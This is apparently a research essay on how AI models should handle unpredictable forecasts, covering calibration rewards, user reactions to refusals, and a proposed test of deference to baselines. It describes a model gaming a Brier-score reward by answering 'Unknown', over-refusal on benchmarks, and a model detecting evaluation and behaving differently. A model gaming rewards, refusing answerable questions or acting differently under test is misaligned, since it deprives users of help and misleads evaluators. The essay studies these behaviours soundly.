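Another option is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly if the model also chooses the answer.

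Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is just the negative Brier score, an honest attempt with 60% confidence earns −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 on average. If the model instead writes "Unknown" and states 0% confidence, the reward is 0, because the answer is certain to be marked wrong and the stated confidence is therefore perfectly accurate. Giving up earns more on every question the model isn't sure to get right.

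Adding a point for a correct answer fixes this. A model that is right with probability *c* and reports that probability then gets an average reward of *c* − *c*(1 − *c*) = *c*², which is above zero and rises with *c*. But if the Brier penalty is twice as large, the average reward becomes 2*c*² − *c*, which is negative when *c* is below 50%, so the model does best by giving up on its harder questions.

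The trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. The table shows how accurately Qwen 2.5 3B, another small model, answered questions about supplied documents after the researchers removed two of the documents at random.

| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
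| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A reward that combined correctness with the ordinary Brier score preserved accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, it also left the model well calibrated, while rewarding correctness alone left it overconfident. But another reward with the right theoretical properties, which punishes overconfidence more heavily, reduced accuracy on the easier problems in a different mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

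This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such penalties over many confidence thresholds produces a reward that encourages both effort and honest confidence. If a threshold *t* gets a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the average is exactly the correctness reward combined with the ordinary Brier score, so a model trained on that combination is in effect scored under all the penalties at once.

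A forecaster who has to give the probability of a fixed event can't use the trick of writing "Unknown", because the forecast doesn't affect whether the event happens. The problem returns when an assistant chooses what to predict. It could say with 99% confidence that the euro will be worth between $0.50 and $2.00, which would be well calibrated but useless. A developer who rewards calibration in forecasts should therefore set the question in advance.

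Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do when it lacks the information it needs. It could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess and state a confidence near zero. When forecasting, the model can avoid this choice by giving the base rate as its probability.

### Training on market prices

Because single outcomes are noisy feedback, Levy trained small models to match market prices instead. The questions came from the 512 most-traded Polymarket markets. The models received a short news summary and were not meant to see the price, but eight of the 1,024 summaries across two versions of the experiment gave it exactly or nearly. The closer a model's forecast was to the market's probability, the higher its reward.

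Levy first tested the idea on school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75, treating each answer as the probability of an event. When the reward used the true probability, the model reached about 75% accuracy. When the reward used a simulated outcome, accuracy averaged about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% it reached when the reward depended only on the answer's format.

Answers to the Polymarket questions received a logarithmic score measured against the market price, where higher is better. Training raised the average score of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) from −1.66 to −0.42. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored −0.31 and −0.41 after training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62 without this training.

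These scores should be compared with a naive baseline, which Levy doesn't give. With natural logarithms, always answering 50% scores −0.69, so Claude was only slightly better than that and the untrained small models were worse. Always answering the average market price might do much better. It would score about −0.33 if that average were 10%, and −0.42 if it were 15%. Heavily traded markets often include many unlikely candidates or events, so averages in that range are plausible. The small models may therefore have learned little more than that most of these events were unlikely. That would also explain why models of different sizes ended up with similar scores, although Levy attributes the similarity to the limited information in the summaries.

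Even if the models learned more than the average, the method has a drawback. A model rewarded for matching the price learns the market's errors along with its information, and gets a lower reward whenever it has a more accurate estimate and gives it. The method could still be useful for questions that have no market, since an assistant can look up the price when a market exists.

Levy also tried training models on the outcomes of real questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. These answers didn't reflect the base rate, even though they looked modest. Levy later noted that the training algorithm included a step that other researchers have since linked to poor calibration, so a better method might have avoided this result.

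### What developers ask for

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave, and judges or automated graders can apply it. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without saying how large the differences are. The ranking therefore doesn't settle how often a model should guess. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If no answer is worth 0.01, the model should almost always guess, but if it is worth 0.99, the model should almost never answer.

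The ranking is even harder to apply to forecasts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that some real-world questions are unanswerable and that models can abstain when uncertain. But if the euro is worth $1.11 in March, a strict grader would mark "about $1.09" as wrong and rank it below a refusal, even though it was the best forecast available in December.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains models on written principles, including truthfulness. DeVilling objects that the human preference data still prioritize helpfulness and harmlessness. Truthfulness alone wouldn't determine how to rank the answers about the euro anyway, since an assistant that expects $1.13 is being truthful when it says so.

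A guideline for forecasts would have to tell judges what to check before the outcome is known. They could look up how well anyone has predicted that kind of quantity over that period, and mark down an answer that departs from the baseline without naming a new fact to justify it. Backus and Little recommend this check on answerability.

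## How people respond when an advisor says it does not know

A user who hears that nobody can predict a share price might accept this and plan for a range of outcomes, or might keep asking other sources until one gives them a number. Experiments suggest that people dislike a bare refusal more than a wrong answer, but don't mind uncertainty when the advisor expresses it as a probability or a range.

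### The effect of having an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

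In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The percentages are shares of the six questions.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: live model (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
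| 2: recorded answers (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment rule shown with every question (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI answer shown without a request (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer some they would have left blank. It also made them overconfident. In the second experiment, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% right, while those with AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right.

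In the third experiment, payment made people more careful, reducing requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. By a rough calculation from the table, paid participants still lost about six cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, which would have lost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone used to a good assistant had some reason to trust this one. The researchers found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly. The experiments are better evidence of how strongly an answer can suppress people's doubts than of how irrational people are.

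The researchers also didn't test what would have happened if the AI had admitted ignorance. And the colour of a turtle is a fact that somebody knows, unlike next March's exchange rate. Still, the results suggest that a confident guess could weaken a user's reasonable doubts about whether anyone can predict the euro.

### Satisfaction with refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The researchers showed 599 American adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a response from an AI system. Zero, two or four of the responses were refusals, depending on the group. Half of the rest were correct and half were wrong.

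Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on ratings like these would encourage guessing.

People were a little more satisfied with refusals when the AI explained that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who asks about one share after another might therefore tire of even well-explained refusals.

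The participants didn't have to act on the answers, so a wrong one didn't harm them. The questions also had known answers, so an advisor that refused was failing to give an answer that existed. People might be more forgiving if they understood that nobody has the answer, but the explanations in this experiment didn't include that.

Refusals didn't lower people's average rating of the system as a whole, but people who strongly disliked ambiguity rated a system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so the users who most want a definite answer may also be the most easily misled by a confident guess.

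Participants also rated the refusing system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. So users probably won't trust an assistant more on other subjects just because it admits it can't predict share prices.

### Whether people follow later advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on what people do after an advisor declines to help, which satisfaction ratings don't show. The 455 participants each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Every decision had two good options, and the others were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice.

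One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed only "No advice available." on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but they chose the two decisions at random. Because the AI's recommendations were always sound in both groups, the experiment measured reactions to an AI that sometimes withholds advice, not the benefit of withholding bad advice.

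Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other 340 participants could be due to chance, but the two groups' reactions differed significantly (p = 0.016). Actual accuracy on the decisions didn't predict who would react well, so reactions depended on how expert people thought they were.

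Withholding some advice from self-rated experts mainly kept them from becoming less likely to follow the AI's recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where these participants had first chosen a poor option. Before any advice was withheld, the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation at similar rates, 57% and 61%. Later, the rate fell to 41% in the group that always received advice and rose slightly to 67% in the group that had some advice withheld.

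The researchers attribute this to mental effort, since confident people find it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a rise of about 15, so most of the effect is unexplained.

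Another possibility is that the advice annoyed people in the first group. Where the second group saw "No advice available.", the first group got a recommendation to choose the other good option, which was pointless for anyone who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the experiment had only 115 such people, so this check could easily have missed an effect.

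Being followed more often isn't a benefit in itself, and the AI had good answers for these decisions. Still, the finding suggests that an assistant that gives forecasts can stay silent when it has nothing to add without necessarily losing the attention of confident users. A professional investor might be more willing to hear real news from an assistant that hasn't offered an opinion on every price movement. The result for other users is less encouraging, though the AI declined by saying "No advice available.", which is about the least helpful way to do it. Wolczynski and colleagues left other wordings to future research.

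### Reasons to look elsewhere

AVA, an assistant for policy researchers, declines more helpfully. It answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests another way to search. For *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of AVA's more than 2,200 users.

Most of the 20 users appreciated AVA's honesty when it said it did not know. One called "I don't know" "half of the answer", because it showed where research was missing. Others rephrased the question. But one said they would use Google if AVA kept declining to answer, and another thought "I don't know" sounded rude. Several of the researchers work for the World Bank, so the users may have spoken more politely about AVA to them than they would have to a stranger.

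Switching to Google is sensible when AVA's library lacks a fact that someone else has published. It doesn't help someone who wants to know a share price three months from now, because they will find plenty of price targets stated with confidence and no reliable way to choose between them. If an advisor says only "I don't know", the user has to guess whether searching would help.

One user suggested that AVA say "I am still learning about this" instead of "I don't know". That is friendlier, but it would be misleading for a share price, because it implies that the assistant will be able to answer once it has learned more. Another user had asked about one region and received useful information about a different one. He wanted AVA to offer such near matches and then ask for details that would narrow the search. An advisor making a forecast can do something similar by giving the base rate for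 comparable cases and asking what is different about this one.

### Uncertain advice and uncertain advisors

People may dislike a hesitant advisor without disliking uncertain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguished between the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, often a sports match, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors.

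Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants thought less of an advisor who began with "I am not sure, but I think" than of one who just said that the Chicago Cubs would win. But they rated "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" at least as highly as the flat prediction, and the same was true of saying that the Cubs were "more likely" to win or giving a range for the total score. The exception was "probably", which people disliked from an advisor who otherwise sounded confident. When participants chose directly between two advisors, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice.

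In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people act on such advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted sports results, Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences, then saw an advisor's best guess, either alone or with a range, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In most studies, they chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's for a cash bonus. In 11 of the 12, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant.

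Most of the advice in these experiments was close to a naive baseline. The sports forecasts came from betting markets or simple calculations from past results. The studies suggest that people will accept a baseline forecast, especially with a range around it. But the researchers presented the numbers as the predictions of an advisor or a statistical model, and didn't test whether people would still accept a forecast after learning that it was only the market's price or a simple rule.

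Adding a range made advice more persuasive regardless of its quality, so an assistant that predicts $1.13 for the euro could probably persuade more users by adding "with a 75% chance of $1.08 to $1.18". Developers therefore can't judge how good a forecast is by whether users accept it.

Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on a language model's answers. Such hesitant wording is helpful when the answer may be wrong and the user can check it. It is unsuitable for a baseline forecast, because the user might reject the most reliable number available in favour of a bolder one.

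An advisor can also present the difficulty as a fact about the market rather than about itself. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) supports the impersonal form, at least for statements of certainty. The same may not hold for statements of uncertainty, but "nobody can reliably predict this" is more informative than "I can't predict this."

### A reply to a share-price question

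Suppose a user asks what a share that now trades at $80 will be worth in three months. An assistant could reply, "I'm unable to answer that question." This avoids a false prediction, but leaves the user without a number or a reason, and with the impression that another source might know. A better reply would be:

> I forecast a price of about $80, the same as today's. This forecast assumes no change and isn't my own view of the company. It is hard to beat over a few months because the price already reflects what investors know, and most attempts to improve on it have failed. The price will almost certainly move, though. Judging by its past swings, there is about a 75% chance that it will be between $66 and $94 in three months, and it is about as likely to rise as to fall. The company's next results could move it sharply, but nobody can reliably predict the direction. If there is major news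 before then, such as a takeover offer, the price will usually adjust within minutes, and the new price would replace $80 as the forecast. If you are deciding whether to buy or sell, I can help you work out whether you could afford a fall to $66 or lower.

The 75% range extends about 1.15 standard deviations, or $14, either side of $80, assuming that the share's three-month changes are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15%, or $12. A real assistant would need to look up the current price and calculate the range from the share's history.

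The reply begins with the number because the user asked for it and because people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment reacted badly to getting no answer. It then identifies the number as a baseline, since deferring to the market without saying so would pass off the market's price as the assistant's own analysis. The explanation is about the market rather than the assistant, so the user has less reason to look for someone who knows the answer.

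The range matters at least as much as the $80. Someone who hears only "about $80" could conclude that the share is stable, and Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that a plain answer can make people far too confident. Refusing has an advantage here because it can't give the user false confidence in a number. A range should reduce that risk, but a user who remembers only the $80 may still be worse off than one who was told that nobody knows.

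Saying what would change the forecast is harder, because other investors will usually have acted on public news about a share before the user asks about it. News would therefore change the price the forecast starts from, but would rarely give the assistant a reason to disagree with the market.

No study appears to have tested a reply that gives a naive baseline, labels it as one and includes an explanation. Wolczynski and colleagues tested silence. Nahar and colleagues tested refusals with and without a brief reason, and they list partial answers and redirections among the responses for future research. AVA gives reasons and suggestions, but its users were looking for published evidence rather than forecasts. Gaertig and Simmons came closest by testing market-based numbers and ranges, but they did not include the label or the explanation.

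An experiment could randomly assign people to the reply above, to a bare refusal or to a confident price target. It would then ask for their own forecast and range and how much they would invest. It could also offer them a second opinion, to see who seeks one. A fourth group could receive the $80 and the range without the "no change" label, which would show whether the label puts people off. The researchers should score participants' final forecasts and ranges against the actual prices of many shares, because satisfaction ratings alone could favour the price target even if it left people with worse forecasts.

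## How to test whether a model will defer

To test whether an assistant will give the naive baseline at the right times, a developer could start with published tests of abstention. These mostly test whether a model notices that a question is faulty or incomplete, and their scoring doesn't account for a baseline answer such as "about $1.09, where it is now".

### What the published tests miss

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Most lack a necessary fact, rest on a false assumption or have several possible meanings. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't say what the dog weighs. The user could supply that missing fact, unlike in a forecast of next March's exchange rate, which nobody knows yet.

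A few of the datasets include questions about the future, and the benchmark treats abstention as the correct response to them. A language model judges whether each response abstains. It can count caveats as abstaining, so "$1.13, though a lot depends on interest rates" might pass while "about $1.09, the same as today" might fail. The judge also receives the correct label before deciding, which could bias its verdict.

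*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) treats requests for forecasts as questions to refuse. In one example, a user asks for next quarter's sales, and the supplied document gives only last quarter's figure, $10 million. The correct response is a code meaning that the question isn't factual, so "about $10 million, if nothing changes" would be marked wrong. This makes sense for the systems the paper studies, which must answer only from supplied documents. But training a general assistant to do well on such items would teach it to abstain rather than defer.

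Adding "use the baseline" as an option is an obvious fix, but a risky one, because a model may choose it merely because it is offered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation". Random words such as "Cerulean" had almost as large an effect as "Unknown", and one model explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect was small on questions that already had four options, and weaker in larger models.

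Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had skipped. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions, but guessing would get 50%. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so many of the abstentions may have been reasonable. The experiment still shows that a model may choose an option largely because it is offered. Testers should therefore ask the model for a forecast and infer from the number whether it deferred, rather than offer deferral as an option.

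### Two sets of questions

The test needs a no-edge set, where the model should give the baseline, and an edge set, where it should use its own view. With only the no-edge set, a model that always deferred would get a perfect score. Similarly, on the short-answer questions in RefusalBench, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

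Good candidates for the no-edge set are exchange rates three months ahead, share prices ten days ahead and heavily traded prediction markets. Another is the direction of market odds. *StakeBench* (2026) found that no language model consistently predicted it better than a baseline that weighted traders' positions by stake size. The gains that did occur were mostly on Manifold, a play-money site, so a tester should leave out Manifold questions.

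The edge set needs the kinds of questions on which this particular model has already improved on the baseline. The test is to estimate the best weight on the model's view from earlier questions, because a model that can't beat a forecast alone may still improve it. In *When Do Language Models Add Value*, the best single model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the recalibrated market, crowd or statistical forecast, but combining that forecast with the models' views still improved it by 3.35%. Questions with an intermediate best weight, such as 0.3, belong in neither set because the right answer is a blend.

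A tester can't take these labels from another model or another set of questions. The best combination in *AIA Forecaster* gave the system most of the weight on one set of market questions and about a third on another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models that received a candidate answer from another source. Deciding from the source alone wasn't best for any of them, because the value of the advice also depended on how likely the model was to get that item right by itself.

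Labelling takes a lot of data. If the model's views are about 20 points from the baseline, as in the earlier example of the weighting rule, and the best weight is actually zero, a tester would need roughly 500 settled questions to show that the weight is below 0.2. A smaller sample is acceptable for exchange rates and share prices because other forecasters have a long record on them.

The two sets should otherwise be as alike as possible. "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" and "Will it rain in Leeds on 5 March?" differ only in the date. If the baseline is the local frequency of rain, an assistant that can look up tomorrow's forecast has an edge only on the first question.

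Each baseline also has to fit its question. For ForecastBench questions without a market price or crowd forecast, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calculated base rates by source and question type. Among questions about political violence, the base rate was 23% for any increase but rounded to 0% for a tenfold spike. If a tester used one average for both, a model would be right to reject it.

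### Running the test

For each question, the tester would:

1. Start a new conversation, give the model the question and a fixed set of evidence, and ask for its forecast. This is its own view.
2. Give the model the baseline, including its date and how it was calculated, without advising the model to follow it.
3. Ask what forecast it would give the user, with a short explanation followed by a number.
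4. Repeat all of this in a new conversation under expert framing, for example by telling the model that it is a senior currency strategist.

A response counts as deference if its final number is within about one percentage point of the baseline and its explanation identifies that number as the baseline. The tester should count refusals separately, along with responses that copy the number without saying where it came from. If the model's own view was already within five points of the baseline, the tester should leave that question out of the deference rates under both framings, because the final answer reveals little about deference.

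Asking for the model's own view first matters because seeing another forecast changes that view. In *When Do Language Models Add Value*, combining the models' forecasts with an outside forecast improved the Brier score by 0.00153 when the models hadn't seen the outside forecast before answering, but by only 0.00072 when they had.

The model's first answer can also influence its last one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models favoured their first answer when they could still see it. When the researchers hid that answer, opposing advice changed the models' confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. A tester therefore has to either show or hide the first answer consistently across runs. Showing it is closer to a real conversation, but testing both versions would show how much visibility affects the result.

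A model might also adopt any number it receives. The tester can check for this by sometimes supplying a false baseline, such as a base rate from an unrelated question. If the model accepts false baselines as often as real ones, its high deference rate only shows that it is compliant. Models have some ability to spot bad forecasts. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models charts of past data with forecasts attached, half of which had been deliberately distorted. The best model scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors or false alarms, and a human expert scored 0.97. In a related test with sales data, all the models struggled most when a forecast left out the jump in sales that an upcoming promotion should cause. Models may therefore have trouble with the edge set, where they have to notice what the baseline leaves out.

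The neutral prompt shouldn't hint at expertise, although the standard instructions did in some experiments on expert roles. A third prompt, the same length as the expert prompt but giving the model an irrelevant profession, would show whether any change comes from the expertise or just from the extra text.

These steps test whether a model will use a baseline that the tester supplies. To test whether it will use one without that suggestion, the tester can ask the question once, with today's value somewhere in the evidence, and check whether the model gives that value as its answer.

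### Three measures

The simplest measure is the deference rate on the no-edge set minus the deference rate on the edge set. It ranges from −100 to 100 percentage points, and higher is better. Aggarwal used the same calculation for how often a model declines to answer.

The deference rate treats a model that moves nine-tenths of the way to the baseline the same as one that doesn't move at all. The second measure, the weight the model actually places on its own view, captures partial moves. Call the baseline *b*, the model's own view *m*, its final forecast *f* and the outcome *y*. Over all the questions in a set,

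actual weight = Σ(*f* − *b*)(*m* − *b*) / Σ(*m* − *b*)²

The formula for the best weight is the same, except that the outcome *y* replaces the final forecast *f*. The actual weight minus the best weight is how much the model overrates its own view.

A tester could instead calculate a weight for each question and average the weights, but small gaps between the baseline and the model's own view can produce extreme weights. If the baseline is 50%, the model's view is 51% and its final answer is 53%, the weight is 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on how people use advice, dealt with this problem by excluding gaps below five units and limiting each ratio to between 0 and 1. Here, that limit would hide any movement away from the baseline after the model saw it. The formula above works without either rule because it gives small gaps little influence.

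*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) made a similar comparison between actual and best weights, but for a user's answer instead of the model's own forecast. It tested how strongly seven models' investment advice responded to a person's stated tolerance for risk. This measure is noisy because people give different answers at different times. In a panel survey, the answers had a reliability of 0.47, and other facts about the person already explained 0.21 of the variation. The best weight for the answer was therefore (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33. Five of the models gave it between 0.96 and 1.00, and two Claude models gave it 0.89 and 0.77, so the gap between actual and best weight can be large.

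The third measure is the average of (*f* − *y*)² − (*b* − *y*)², the error added relative to copying the baseline. A positive number means users would have been better off with the baseline. As with the copying score on ForecastBench, the comparison is with something anyone could do without a model.

### A worked example

Suppose each set has 100 questions. With the neutral prompt, a model defers on 70 no-edge questions and 20 edge questions, a difference of 50 points. Under expert framing, it defers on 40 and 10, a difference of 30 points.

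To calculate the error, suppose also that the model's view is always 20 points from the baseline, and that the model keeps that view whenever it doesn't defer. The best weight on the view is 0 in the no-edge set and 0.8 in the edge set. Within each set, whether the model defers is unrelated to how good its view is. Compared with deferring, keeping its view then raises the expected squared error by 0.04 on a no-edge question and lowers it by 0.024 on an edge question.

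| Behaviour | Defers, no edge | Defers, edge | Difference | Error added, no edge | Error added, edge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral prompt | 70% | 20% | 50 points | +0.0120 | −0.0192 | −0.0036 |
| Expert framing | 40% | 10% | 30 points | +0.0240 | −0.0216 | +0.0012 |
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never defers | 0% | 0% | 0 points | +0.0400 | −0.0240 | +0.0080 |

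Expert framing helps a little on the edge set, where the model defers on 10 questions instead of 20. But it hurts more on the no-edge set, where the weight the model puts on its own view rises from 0.3 to 0.6, when it should be 0. Overall, the model goes from slightly better than copying the baseline to slightly worse.

Dividing the two deference rates would be misleading. The ratio is 3.5 with the neutral prompt and 4 under expert framing, so the expert would look more discerning. The difference between the rates can also mislead, since 70% and 20% give the same result as 50% and 0%. The tester should always report both rates alongside it.

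The average error depends on what users ask. If four out of five questions were like the no-edge set, even the neutral prompt would do about 0.006 worse than copying the baseline. So a developer should weight the two sets by how often each kind of question comes up in real use.

With 100 independent questions in each set, the 50-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 20-point fall under expert framing has a margin of about 16 points, or probably less because both prompts use the same questions. The added error of 0.024 is harder to measure. If the baselines are near 50%, its standard error is about 0.016, so the tester would need several hundred questions to be confident that the added error is above zero.

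### What could distort the results

A tester can immediately score questions whose outcomes are known, but the model may know those outcomes too. A model that remembers how the euro's exchange rate moved would be right to keep its own view, but the test would count this as a failure to defer. Telling the model to ignore anything from after the question's date doesn't help, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably date what they know.

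Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Little news about it appears afterwards, so questions written from later news will rarely mention it, and most companies in the test will be ones that survived. Searches limited to earlier dates can also leak outcomes. One returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

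The best protection is to use questions that are still open. The deference rates and the actual weight don't depend on the outcomes, so the tester can calculate them the same day and add the error once the questions resolve. Tao and colleagues test a model only on questions opened after its release, and they save the search results so that every run reads the same evidence. Changing the search provider moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. If the neutral and expert versions searched separately, the tester might therefore mistake a difference in search results for an effect of the role.

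The baseline has to date from the point where the model's information ends. For settled questions, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used the last market price before each model's training data ended. If nobody had traded by then, it used the market's starting probability, which is 50% by default. That starting probability reflects no trader's judgement, so a test of deference should drop those questions.

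A model can pass a deference test by relying on wording, as it could have done with the word "will" in Aggarwal's tests. Both sets of questions in a deference test are about the future, so "will" doesn't distinguish them, but other words could. If every currency question were in the no-edge set, a model could pass by deferring whenever a question mentioned a currency. It would then also defer when asked for a month's average exchange rate with one day left, which it could nearly calculate. A tester can check for such cues by training a simple word-counting program to tell the sets apart. If the program succeeds, the questions need rewriting.

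The answer format matters too, since Aggarwal's trained model did much worse when a strict format left it no room to reason. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The tester should leave room for reasoning before the number, score only what the user would see, and repeat the test with a short format if the product uses one.

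Software that reads the answers can introduce errors. One of Aggarwal's trained models appeared to give unreadable answers 13.2% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.5% when the software accepted other labels for the same decision. In another experiment, one model's answers were unreadable 75% of the time, and the scoring counted these as not committing to a forecast. A test of deference should report unreadable answers separately. Otherwise, a formatting problem could make a model look modest.

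Some no-edge questions may have the wrong label, as Aggarwal's weather questions perhaps did. Suppose a model defers on 70% of the questions where it has no edge and 20% of those where it has one. If it has an edge on 20 of the 100 questions labelled no-edge, its deference rate on that set falls from 70% to 60%, and the difference between the two sets falls from 50 points to 40. Mislabelling therefore makes a discerning model look worse than it is. Once the outcomes are known, the tester should estimate the best weight again and remove from the no-edge set any kind of question where that weight is clearly above zero.

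Even correct labels go out of date, because AI forecasting has improved quickly. A new model may have an edge where its predecessor had none, and an old test would mark the new model down for using it. The tester should re-estimate the best weights for each new model, and whenever a model gets better search tools. Until there is enough evidence to do this, the old label is a sensible default. The system in *When Do Language Models Add Value* similarly returns the outside forecast unchanged until it has at least 150 settled questions to learn from.

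Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Few users ask for a forecast, supply a baseline and then ask again, so a capable model could infer what the tester wants and defer more than it normally would. Published questions make this easier because they can end up in training data. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that a family of models they tested had been trained on some examples from one of their datasets. A tester can keep the questions private, write new ones for each round and place some of them in ordinary requests, such as help with a travel budget. If the model defers less often in those requests than in the formal test, the lower rate better predicts what users will get.
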